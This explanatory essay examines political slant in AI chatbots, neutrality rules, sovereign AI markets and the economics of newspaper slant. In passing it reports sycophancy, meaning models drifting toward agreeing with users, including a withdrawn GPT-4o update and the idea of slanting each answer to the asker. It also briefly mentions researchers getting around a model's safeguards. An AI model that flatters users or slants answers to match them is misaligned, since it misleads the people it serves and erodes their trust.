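Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" limits which models federal agencies may buy, so companies have a commercial reason to show that theirs are even-handed.

The procurement guidance that followed is narrower than the order's title suggests. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall quotes its central rule, under which developers must not "intentionally" build partisan or ideological views into a model's output unless the user has asked for those views or can easily see them. An official could therefore ask for a libertarian critique of a regulation and get one. The word "intentionally" also seems to exempt a lean that a model picked up from web text without anyone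 wanting it. Read literally, the rule is aimed at slant that is hidden and deliberate, and many of the leans that researchers have measured may be neither.

Critics doubt that the order is neutral. The ideologies it lists to avoid, which also include "transgenderism" and intersectionality, are ones that conservatives tend to reject. Brookings describes the administration as pressing companies towards conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". A company that wants federal contracts has to work out what the current administration considers neutral, and the next administration may disagree.

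### Why rival opinionated models might be worse

David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) makes the best-developed argument for neutrality over variety. Rozado wrote the report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. He measured the political preferences of 20 conversational models in four ways. He checked whether they used two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", more than those typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He also classified their policy recommendations, rated their tone towards 290 public figures, and gave them political quizzes. Most of the models leaned left, by varying amounts.

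Rozado thinks this shared bias is harmful if it continues, because people who trust the models may come to think more alike, while others will see AI as a tool of manipulation and stop trusting it. But Rozado also expects that cheaper fine-tuning and better open models could bring a range of ideological, moral and religious models, and considers that dangerous too. People might pick the model that agrees with them and hear less from anyone else, which would deepen polarization. Rozado therefore concludes that developers should keep models accurate on facts and neutral on lawful questions of value that divide people by party.

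This argument is close to the cheap-training argument for many models, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about whether the outcome would be good. LeCun could reply that Rozado's preferred option doesn't exist, because every model has some bias, and that many biases are safer than one. Rozado's measurements don't settle this, because they show that models are biased but not that the bias polarizes anyone. Diverse models will polarize people only if users choose them for their views and then change or harden their own views. A neutral model might not restore trust either. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a stronger left-leaning slant than Democrats did in the same answers, so an answer that one party accepts as neutral may still look biased to the other.

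Brookings reaches the same conclusion as Rozado from a different political starting point. It recommends against training conservative alternatives to the mainstream chatbots and against giving in to the government's idea of neutrality, arguing that either would "further polarize an already siloed information ecosystem". Instead, it wants developers to recruit raters from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds, make safeguards harder to get around, and agree on a test that outsiders can run. These are sensible ways to reduce a lean that raters introduce, but they would do less about one that comes from the pre-training text. The warning about polarization is a prediction, since Brookings tested how chatbots answer quizzes and did not study their effects on users.

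### Choosing a viewpoint openly

A model can adapt to political views that its user states or to views that it guesses the user holds. In his early promise to personalize ChatGPT, Altman did not specify which it would do. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall argues that companies should make users choose the viewpoint themselves.

Hall imagines someone who asks a model whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, and then asks what they personally should think. A model that personalizes silently might notice from the user's history that they care strongly about trans inclusion, and present the strongest case against restrictions. The user would find this convincing but never learn that some treatments may carry risks for children or that several European countries have tightened their rules. Hall accepts that these facts might not change the user's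 mind, but they would still help the user talk to people who disagree.

Hall distrusts the guess mainly because people asking about politics are often ambivalent, angry or just testing the model, so their intent is hard to read. A model that tries to infer what they want will drift towards agreeing with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, and said it would rely less on inferred intent. Hall also expects people to become suspicious when they discover that a persuasive system has been making hidden guesses about them, as happened with social media.

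Hall built a rough web app to show the alternative. A user asks a political question and first gets a neutral answer from Gemini, guided by instructions that Hall drew from the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI and Grok. The user can then pick a viewpoint from a menu, such as libertarian or MAGA, and read an answer written from that position. The app changes only the prompt, so one model supplies every viewpoint.

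A commercial chatbot could offer the choice in several ways, and Hall finds a drawback in each. It could invite the user to see a partisan analysis after the neutral answer, but few people might accept. It could show opposing answers side by side, which would guarantee users saw both, but some would find the extra text annoying and someone would have to choose which two views to show. It could also ask people to pick a persona before they start. That is a nuisance when most conversations have nothing to do with politics, and it could leave users in an echo chamber.

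Somebody also has to write the personas, and a company that writes them all may produce caricatures. Hall suggests that political groups could help write them, or that anyone could offer one in a marketplace. That marketplace would be a small version of the one LeCun wants, but it would sit inside a single company's product. The company would decide which personas to list and how to rank them.

A menu would be most useful when a user demands a choice without saying what they value. In the forced-choice test that Bot Mutiny describes, Grok and OpenAI's model agreed on fewer than 10% of nearly 500 midterm races. OpenAI's model chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The prompt asked for a candidate but not for a political viewpoint, so the model's own lean determined its choice. With a menu, the model could first ask what the voter cares about.

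It is less clear whether companies would want to do this. Hall says they still need to measure how much engagement they would lose. If people spend more time with a chatbot that quietly agrees with them, companies will make more money from that than from the menu.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Many critics reject the approach because they think a neutral model can't exist. According to Brookings, Stanford researchers argued in June 2025 that training data contain biases, that users bring political signals into a conversation, and that a moderate position is still a position. Wording isn't neutral either. People who support the treatments in Hall's example tend to call them "gender-affirming care", while opponents often avoid the term, so a model has to decide whether to use it before presenting any arguments.

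Giving both sides doesn't remove the problem, because a model must first decide which disputes are open. Take the death penalty. Harrison describes an answer from an Alibaba model that called for abolition on grounds of fairness and left out both deterrence and victims' families. A Google model's neutral answer presented strong arguments from each side and noted that US states remain divided. For an American, the Google answer is more balanced. But in the European Union, where no member state has the death penalty, giving both sides equal weight would make a fringe position look mainstream.

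Neutrality can also favour the status quo. A model that always answers that a matter is complex and opinions differ gives people little reason to change anything, and those who want change may reasonably consider that a slant. "There's no clean solution to this," Hall told Harrison. Hall advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on and be neutral about the rest, in effect admitting that the neutral model will have some opinions.

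Defenders reply that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The Stanford researchers, by Brookings' account, agree that perfect neutrality is impossible but think developers can approximate it. A model could decline some political questions, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label a one-sided answer as one-sided. Hall and two colleagues suggest judging how neutral a model is by how people perceive its answers. They showed models' answers to Americans of both parties and found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less biased and more trustworthy. A company could keep adjusting its model until neither party saw much slant. Hall acknowledges the risk that an answer can seem neutral but be factually wrong.

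Researchers and AI companies also disagree about how to approximate neutrality. The Stanford researchers include refusing to answer as one way to do it, but OpenAI's test counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic wants its refusal rate as low as possible. A refusal takes no side but leaves the user without an answer, and Hall doubts that companies can keep refusing people who insist on one.

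Two models can be compared against a stated standard even though perfect neutrality is impossible, and an answer with both sides' best arguments is more even-handed than an answer with only one side's. But someone has to choose the standard, and both companies built their tests around US politics. OpenAI reports early signs that its main types of bias are consistent across regions. That may be true, since one-sided coverage is a fault anywhere, but the sides that deserve coverage differ between countries. Ko's Taiwanese test and Beijing's rules require opposite answers about Taiwan, so a model that set out both positions would fail the test and break the rules.

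## The case that buyers pay for quality and control, not opinions

Some people think a model's political answers matter little to whoever pays for it, unlike those who want many opinionated models or one even-handed model, who think these answers matter a great deal. On this view, a ministry or a bank buys sovereign AI because it fears losing access to a model, control of its data, or bargaining power with its supplier. The buyer also gets the model's views on Taiwan or the death penalty, but doesn't choose the model for them. Sovereign AI could therefore be a large business even if there is never a large market for AI opinions.

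### What companies sell as sovereignty

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the main sovereignty products of five American companies, along with a less systematic selection of smaller firms around the world. Most of their findings concern machines, data and law.

Nvidia sells "AI factories", data centres with the chips, networking and software already chosen. Some can be running within 90 days. By June 2026, Nvidia had led or supported such projects in 25 countries, often with the national telecoms company as the operator. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue.

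Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services sell cloud computing with varying degrees of separation from the parent company. A Microsoft customer can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud so that Microsoft can't read the data. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud on Google's technology under French control. Defence and intelligence agencies can buy systems with no connection to the provider's global network, and sometimes none to the internet.

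OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its programme for governments by June. Iceland gave the company language data in exchange for access to its models. Of the five companies, only OpenAI makes political values central to its pitch, presenting the programme as a democratic answer to "authoritarian versions of AI" from China. Yet the first big partner for its overseas data centres was the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House, an American group that rates political liberty, classes as "not free". OpenAI says such partnerships can make governments more liberal, but the Emirates probably signed up for the computing power.

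Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign AI products often shift a country's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. A country that builds on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel. Britain was counting on a large OpenAI data-centre project until OpenAI shelved it. Smaller firms sell local clouds and local-language models, but they too rely on foreign suppliers, at least for chips. Sellers use "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and whose law covers it, more than where its parts come from.

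Stanford HAI, which published the survey, has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google. Those companies probably wouldn't have wanted the finding about dependence, though they would welcome the advice that governments accept some reliance on American suppliers. A bigger limitation is that the survey covered only products whose sellers talk about sovereignty. It would have missed a chatbot like Arya, which Gab sells on its politics, so it can't show how the markets for sovereign and opinionated AI compare in size.

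### What buyers say they want

Customer surveys also suggest that buyers value control. In *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Linux Foundation, the top reasons for interest in sovereign AI were control of data (72%) and national security (69%). Bargaining power is another reason to want control. In IBM's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, 71% of organisations said they would find it difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model, and a supplier that knows this can raise its prices. According to GSMA Intelligence's *Tech sovereignty moves up the agenda*, businesses would pay an average of 13% more for sovereign technology.

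All three organisations have an interest in these answers. The Linux Foundation promotes open-source software, IBM sells sovereign systems, and GSMA Intelligence belongs to the trade body for mobile operators, some of which run Nvidia's AI factories. People also tend to promise more in surveys than they later pay. But even the promised premium of 13% is modest, which suggests that most businesses wouldn't accept a much worse or much more expensive product to get more control.

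Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has given one of the clearest definitions of what these buyers are after. In Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, sovereignty means deciding who sees your data, who modifies your systems and who can turn them off. Gomez proposes three tests:

- The customer can tailor the model to its own needs and decides how and when it changes.
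- The data stay in the country, and no outside company can get into the systems that hold them.
- The customer can move the system to other machines and keep it running if a supplier shuts down its services.

OpenAI's country partners would fail the first test because they can't modify the underlying model. Cohere's customers would do well on all three, since Cohere sells models they can install and run in their own secure environments. Gomez complains that others treat sovereignty as branding, but the definition also works as marketing for Cohere.

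This seems to match how Cohere finds customers. 장 (2026), in *[유미's 픽] 미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화* reports that Cohere and its French rival Mistral concentrate on governments, banks, hospitals and other heavily regulated buyers. Asked what sets Cohere apart, its Asia-Pacific head named predictable costs and control of data.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Until June 2026, the fear of losing access was mostly hypothetical. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

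The US government imposed the export controls because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, as MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The models' opinions had nothing to do with the decision. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later. Anthropic then began gradually restoring Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was cleared for release to American organisations.

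The episode strengthened the argument from access by showing that a government could cut off foreign customers overnight when they had done nothing wrong. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The episode also exposed the limits of some sovereignty products. Keeping data in a French data centre under French law protects the data, but it can't bring back a model that its American owner has withdrawn.

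The political reaction is even stronger evidence. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal, a French centrist, and the far-right party leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those who responded by calling for AI sovereignty. These politicians would want a chatbot to give very different answers about immigration, but they all wanted one that Washington couldn't switch off, which for them was a matter of quality.

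Buyers may still disagree about how much to give up for such protection. Mistral's models lag behind the best American ones, so a hospital that moved to Mistral in June would have gained security and lost some capability. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not be worth an all-out race. The European Commission proposed a cautious cloud law nine days before the shutdown. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest.

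### What national programmes promise

The reasons governments give for paying for their own AI include national security, resilience, economic competitiveness, and the inclusion of local cultures and languages, according to Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, says that Europeans mainly want to protect data, that the Middle East and much of Asia want to build a local industry, and that smaller economies fear that a supplier will cut them off.

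South Korea's programme, AI for All, is due to launch on 15 December 2026. Three groups of companies, led by the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the messaging company Kakao, will offer all Koreans a free chatbot and, later, agents that can do tasks such as booking train tickets. The science minister has promised that the programme will match foreign services in quality, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Its stated aims are to rely less on foreign platforms and to help people who might otherwise miss out on AI, according to CNA's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026).

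The programme's quota for domestic models requires that Korean developers independently trained at least half of the models in each service, and that at least 30% of usage goes to models from other Korean companies, according to Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. A Korean model counts towards the quota whatever its politics. The 30% rule makes more sense as a way to spread business around a young industry than as a way to protect Korean culture, since Kakao's own model is as Korean as its rivals'. In November, the head of the government agency that supports the IT sector said he wants the service to be a platform on which Korean AI companies can grow, as 최 (2026) reports in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*.

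Naver, Korea's largest online platform, stayed out of the free public AI service. The government had dropped it from a related project in January over doubts about the independence of its model's data, not the model's quality. Naver was also reportedly worried about the return on its investment if it had to use other companies' models, according to Nam (2026) in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*.

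The draft budget for 2027 gives AI for All 250 billion won, somewhat under $200 million, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That includes rent for about 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which an official said could serve 10 million people a day. At that level of use, the budget would come to 25,000 won a year for each daily user, and each chip would serve 5,000 people a day.

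Nam's July estimate, based on Nvidia's own speed tests, was far more optimistic. Nam estimated that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day, or about 72,000 per chip, but assumed a model with 70 billion parameters and four short questions per person. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, and a free service with no usage limits could become expensive if people ask it for long pieces of work.

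The same budget includes 5.59 trillion won for models and technology that can compete with the world's best, about 22 times the chatbot's funding. On those figures, South Korea is paying mainly for capability.

India's programme puts more weight on language, where improvements help speakers whatever their political views. In November 2026, the government launched Chariot-1, a pair of models for text and speech that an Indian company trained from scratch under the IndiaAI Mission. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens. Systems designed mainly for English often break Indian scripts into many more tokens, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that the model can apply what it learns in one language to others. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI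 foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Indian text then needs as few as 40% of the tokens that OpenAI's system uses, and that performance in Indian languages rises by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing.

Chariot is one of the first four teams the mission chose to build sovereign models, so its models account for only part of the programme's budget of over $1 billion. Tailoring a model to a language can cost far less. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, told Gordon it had trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Votee's founder argues that governments, the most likely customers for such models, don't need the most powerful models.

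### Whether culture can be kept apart from opinion

Those who expect models to compete on opinions can reasonably reply that language and culture can't be fully separated from opinion, so a country that pays for a culturally fluent model is also paying for a point of view.

Some of the evidence for the control argument also supports this reply. The Linux Foundation's *How to Achieve Independence, Privacy, and Trust in the Adoption of AI*, a summary of its survey, lists building local rules, cultural norms and languages into a model as another important motive. In explaining the first test, Gomez warns that a model trained on global data may not match a nation's values.

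A model also probably can't handle local history or religion well without ever taking a position. South Korea and Japan both claim a group of small islands, which Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and a Korean chatbot has to choose a name for them. KT has partnered with Korea's educational broadcaster, so schoolchildren may well ask its chatbot about Japanese colonial rule. An Indian model will get questions about Ayodhya, where a Hindu crowd demolished a mosque in 1992 and a temple now stands. A reply that gave only dates would be poor, and a fuller reply has to choose whose account comes first.

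Even the choice of languages can be sensitive. Chariot's speech model covers English and ten Indian languages but not Urdu, which tens of millions of Indians speak and which many people associate with Muslims. The reason may be technical, since Urdu uses a script unrelated to those of the other ten, but an Urdu speaker might not see the omission as technical.

National models will have opinions, but people won't necessarily choose them for those opinions. Nearly all Koreans would want a chatbot to say "Dokdo", so within Korea the right name is a matter of quality, like correct spelling. It is a matter of taste only between Korean and Japanese users, who would rarely be choosing between the same two national chatbots. Ayodhya, by contrast, divides Indians themselves, so a single government-backed model can't satisfy both sides. That leaves room for Indian models with rival views, but the IndiaAI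 Mission's stated aims concern languages and domestic capability, not a choice of views.

A foreign company can also supply many of the answers that reflect local views, as OpenAI already offers to do for its partner countries. If a version of ChatGPT used the Korean name "Dokdo" for the disputed islands when answering Koreans, and was better than a Korean model at everything else, the Korean model would have to win customers on price or on control over the data and over who can shut the service off.

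## When selling an opinion pays

People value a chatbot that shares their views, but they may value a better general model more. A Korean chatbot competing with a well-adapted ChatGPT faces this problem, as does any opinionated model. Economists have a standard way to work out which matters more, and they have also studied the problem in newspapers, which have long sold facts and opinions together.

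### Hotelling's line

In 1929, the economist Harold Hotelling described rival shops on a street with customers living along it. A shop's goods are worth less to customers who have to walk further to get them. The street can also stand for a range of tastes. For AI models, it could run from the political left at −1 to the political right at 1, and the walk would stand for the annoyance of getting answers a user disagrees with.

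Suppose that users sit evenly along this line, and that each values a model at its quality minus twice its distance from them. A general model sits at 0 and has a quality of 10. An opinionated model sits at 1 and has a quality of only 9, perhaps because its developer has less money. Both charge the same price. To a user at point *x* on the right half of the line, the general model is worth

10 − 2*x*,

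and the opinionated model is worth

9 − 2(1 − *x*) = 7 + 2*x*.

A user at *x* = 0.75 values the two models equally, so users beyond that point switch to the opinionated one. They occupy 0.25 of a line of length 2, or 12.5% of the market. A user at 0.6 is closer to the opinionated model but still chooses the general one, because its better quality outweighs its blander answers.

The developer also has to cover the cost of training, which is the same however many people use the model. Entry breaks even when

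share of users × number of users × yearly margin per user = yearly training cost.

If the market has 10 million users and each brings in $20 a year more than they cost to serve, the results are as follows.

| Quality of the opinionated model | Users who switch | Share of the market | Training cost at which entry breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no gap) | beyond 0.5 | 25% | $50 million a year |
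| 9 | beyond 0.75 | 12.5% | $25 million a year |
| 8.5 | beyond 0.875 | 6.25% | $12.5 million a year |
| 8 | nobody | 0% | never |

A small market can support an opinionated model if training is cheap enough. With 100,000 users and a quality of 9, the developer could spend $250,000 a year, about what Votee AI says its Cantonese model cost to train. Cheaper training doesn't necessarily narrow the quality gap, though, because the general model's developer saves too. A higher price hurts the opinionated model in the same way as lower quality. At a quality of 9, it would lose its last user if it charged more than its rival by the amount that one point of quality is worth to users, which is a serious problem when the rival is free.

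Now suppose that users can adjust the general model to their exact taste, but the trouble of finding a setting or writing instructions lowers its value to them by 0.5. The adjusted model is worth 9.5 to anyone on the line. The opinionated model is worth at most 9, to someone exactly at 1, so nobody chooses it. It can attract users only if the quality gap between the two models is smaller than the value lost in adjusting the general one.

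Adjusting a general model may work less well than that. xAI's instructions moved many of Grok's answers to the right, but Grok still leaned left on abortion. If the adjustment removed only half the distance, the opinionated model would keep 8.3% of the market.

The three expectations about AI products rest partly on different guesses about these numbers. People who expect many opinionated models think that users care a lot about distance and that the quality gap will be small. Supporters of a single even-handed model expect it to be cheap to adjust. Those who think buyers pay for quality and control would say that a unit of distance lowers a product's value to most users by far less than 2.

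### Why rivals might move further apart

The models' positions are fixed in this example, but in *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) let newspapers choose their own. They assume that readers like news that confirms their beliefs, and that papers can slant a story by leaving things out but can't invent facts. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two papers could slant this story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One warns of a recession, quotes a gloomy economist and doesn't mention the earlier figure. The other announces a turnaround, quotes a cheerful market strategist and reports only that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points.

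In the model, a reader's satisfaction with a paper is

*u* − *cs*² − *k*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*.

Here *u* is the basic value of reading the news, *s* is the amount of slant, *n* is the news as printed, *b* is the reader's belief and *P* is the price. The number *c* measures how much the reader dislikes slant for its own sake, and *k* measures how much they like confirmation. If the true data are *d*, the reader is happiest with

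*n* = (*cd* + *kb*) / (*c* + *k*),

which lies halfway between the facts and the belief when *c* and *k* are equal.

The effect of competition depends on what readers want. If they want only information (*k* = 0), even a monopoly reports the facts without slant, and a rival only lowers the price. If all readers share a belief, both papers slant the news towards it by the same amount, and competition again affects only the price. This second case would apply to Korean chatbots' use of the name "Dokdo".

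When readers disagree, a newspaper with a monopoly slants towards the middle, but two competing newspapers slant in opposite directions, towards positions more extreme than any reader's. If readers' beliefs run from −1 to 1, the two newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5.

They do this to protect their prices, because a price war is less damaging when rivals are far apart. In the example of the two AI models, an opinionated model at 0.6 would win 22.5% of the market, compared with 12.5% for one at 1, because it would keep users on the far right and gain some moderates. But none of its users would prefer it by much. If the general model cut its price by an amount worth 0.4 to users, the model at 0.6 would lose everyone, while the model at 1 would still have 7.5% of the market.

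The figure of 1.5 depends on the assumption that a reader's annoyance grows with the square of the distance, so it is not a forecast. Mullainathan and Shleifer acknowledge that if annoyance grew linearly, as in the AI example, the newspapers would never settle on stable positions. Their result also requires competition on price, so two free chatbots would have less reason to move to the extremes.

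A company that owned both papers would have no rival to differ from, so it would make neither paper's views more extreme than those of its most extreme readers. By that logic, a lab that wrote many constitutions, or offered Hall's menu of viewpoints, would sell milder opinions than separate companies would.

The model gives some support to LeCun's comparison with newspapers. When two newspapers slant in opposite directions, each prints the facts that the other omits, so a reader of both can piece together the whole story. But anyone who reads only one gets more slanted news than a monopoly would have supplied.

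Readers may also favour a newspaper that agrees with them even if they don't enjoy having their views confirmed. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued in 2006 that people who can't check a story judge its source partly by whether the story sounds right. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a claim is true, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. If the newspaper confirms the claim, the reader should raise the probability that it is always right from 50% to 64%. If the newspaper denies the claim, the reader should lower that probability to 17%. A publisher who wants only a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to print what readers expect.

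The pressure is weaker when readers soon learn the truth, as they do with a weather forecast. But no future event will settle whether Citizens United should stand, so a chatbot user could want accuracy and still end up with the model that agrees with them.

### What newspapers actually did

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American dailies by comparing their language with that of politicians. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper that used more of the Republicans' phrases counted as further to the right.

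The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the differences in measured slant. Ownership explained about 4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation in measured slant is measurement error, so readers' politics could explain around half of the real differences. They also estimate that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation from its most profitable slant, though the margin of error is wide.

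Chatbots have not followed their users' politics in this way. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Americans who rated answers from the major models in 2025 saw a left-wing slant in all of them except Gemini. Grok seemed the furthest left to them, so an owner's politics may predict a chatbot's slant as poorly as a newspaper's. Users' politics don't explain the pattern either, since Americans are divided and the models lean the same way. One likely reason is that each newspaper served one town, while each chatbot serves the whole country. A model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone choosing it, whereas a newspaper's staff have to write its slant themselves.

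Most American towns today have only one daily paper, so they offer little evidence about competition. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) therefore studied papers from 1924, when most dailies had a past or present link to a party. In their model, which takes people's politics as given, a publisher decides whether to enter a town, chooses a party, and then sets prices for readers and advertisers. Households prefer a paper from their own side, and two papers from the same side compete more closely than papers from opposite sides.

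Publishers of the time reasoned similarly. The newspaper owner James Scripps said in 1879 that there was "never a field for a second paper of precisely the same characteristics". His brother E. W. Scripps, whose chain was nominally independent, stressed Republican ideas in towns with established Democratic papers and Democratic ideas where Republicans were entrenched.

Gentzkow and colleagues found that, after accounting for how each town voted, a town's second newspaper was 28 percentage points less likely to be Republican if the first was Republican rather than Democratic. The raw figures hide any effort to be different because Republican towns tend to attract Republican papers. Before the adjustment, the second paper was Republican in 51% of towns where the first was Republican and in 48% of towns where the first was Democratic.

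They then used the model to estimate how much competition mattered. In the baseline simulation, 143 towns had papers from both parties. When each paper chose its party as if it had no rivals, the number fell to 68. When each chose as if the town were evenly split, it rose to 211. Competition roughly doubled the number of towns with both views, while catering to the local majority reduced it.

The market still supplied too little variety, even judged only by its value to readers, advertisers and publishers. With the same number of papers, the best choice of party affiliations and prices would have put both views in 175 towns. A paper that introduces a new view bears the full cost but can't collect the view's full value to readers. In the simulations, a subsidy modelled on cheap newspaper postage increased both diversity and economic welfare. This is a reasonable argument for publicly funding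 national models or LeCun's Project Tapestry, provided people would use the new models.

Another result is less encouraging for LeCun. About 22% of households in the simulation lived in towns with papers from both parties, but only 2.9% of all households read both sides, or about one in eight of those that had the choice.

### How American papers became less partisan

Early American newspapers often depended on politicians for money. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) recounts that Thomas Jefferson, while Secretary of State, used government funds to pay the editor of a paper that supported him. In 1870, only 11% of dailies in large cities called themselves independent of the parties. By 1920, 62% did, or 40% excluding those with labels such as "independent-Republican".

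Their explanation starts with an editor who has a story that would embarrass the paper's own party. Suppressing it pleases politicians, who may repay the favour with money or government printing contracts. Publishing it attracts *C* extra readers, each of whom brings in advertising revenue *a* and costs *c* to supply with a copy. The editor publishes if

*C*(*a* − *c*) > value of the political favour.

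Suppose a politician's favour is worth $50 to an editor who leaves out a story, and each extra reader is worth one cent. If the story would bring in 1,000 extra readers, publishing it earns only $10, so the editor leaves it out. If it would bring in 10,000, publishing earns $100 and the editor runs it. The favour needn't become more valuable as the paper grows, so in a large enough market publishing earns more than the favour is worth.

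Conditions in the United States changed in this way. The real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. Daily circulation rose from 2.6 million to 33 million between 1870 and 1920, and advertising grew from half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64% in 1910. Independent papers gained most in the cities that grew fastest, although city growth accounts for only about a third of their rise.

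Petrova (2009) found that nineteenth-century newspapers were more likely to be independent in places where advertising brought in more money. Those places might have differed from others in other ways, so she also looked at differences in advertising rates that came from rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, and found similar results.

However, a newspaper that calls itself independent can still take sides. During the Teapot Dome bribery scandal of the 1920s, party-aligned newspapers still held back damaging stories, and a writer complained in 1928 that newspapers asked about their politics always answered "independent". *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024) therefore measured how much space newspapers gave to each party's people and events. It found that partisanship declined gradually over the century, almost as much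 after 1920 as before.

That makes it hard to attribute the decline to any single invention or election. Hirano and Snyder tested county population, the balance and volatility of local votes, and the total amount of political coverage. Together, these explained a noticeable part of the decline, but not most of it. They found no significant effect from the spread of radio and television. County population is only a rough stand-in for advertising revenue, so commerce may have mattered more than they could detect. Journalists' growing belief in objectivity is another common explanation.

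Partisan news returned through other media. From 1949, the federal Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. After regulators dropped it in 1987, cable channels, talk radio and websites with clear political leanings grew. Newspapers did not become more partisan again, at least up to 2018, according to Hirano and Snyder. The established papers stayed near the political center while newcomers took positions closer to the extremes, much like the opinionated model on Hotelling's line.

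Falling costs made newspapers less partisan, which complicates the argument that cheap training will produce many opinionated models. The effect depends on which cost falls. Cheaper newsprint reduced the cost of each extra copy, which rewarded papers that sold to everyone. Cable and the web made it easier to start an outlet and survive on a small audience. Cheaper training would help small AI developers as cable helped small broadcasters, but cheaper computing for answering questions would work more like cheap newsprint and favour companies with the most users.

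### Where chatbots differ from newspapers

Politics filled 20% to 40% of newspapers' coverage in the 1890s, according to research that Gentzkow and colleagues cite. People also use chatbots to write code, plan meals and draft letters, and a model's politics hardly matter for those tasks. In the AI example, if each unit of distance lowered a model's value to users by 1 instead of 2, the opinionated model with a quality of 9 would attract no users. If each unit lowered it by 4, the model's share would rise to 18.75%. An opinionated model therefore has the best chance with users who often ask about things its viewpoint affects, such as a religious school that wants help with its lessons.

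People can also use more than one chatbot. Someone might write code with Claude and ask a partisan model about the news. The partisan model would then have to compete only on political questions, where it might be nearly as good. But it would get only a small part of that person's use, and probably little of their money.

A second difference is that a newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, so it has to choose a point on the line, while a chatbot can give every user a different answer. This makes the general model a much stronger competitor, but it doesn't guarantee less slant. If users like confirmation as much as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume, the most profitable general model would slant each answer towards the views of the person asking.

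Individual answers also make slant harder to see. The newspaper models assume readers know roughly what slant they are buying, and anyone could compare two front pages at a newsstand. Hall points out that chatbot users can't easily see how a model built its answer or what it assumed. A company can't attract customers with a viewpoint they don't notice, so it has to advertise an opinionated model's politics, as Gab does with Arya.

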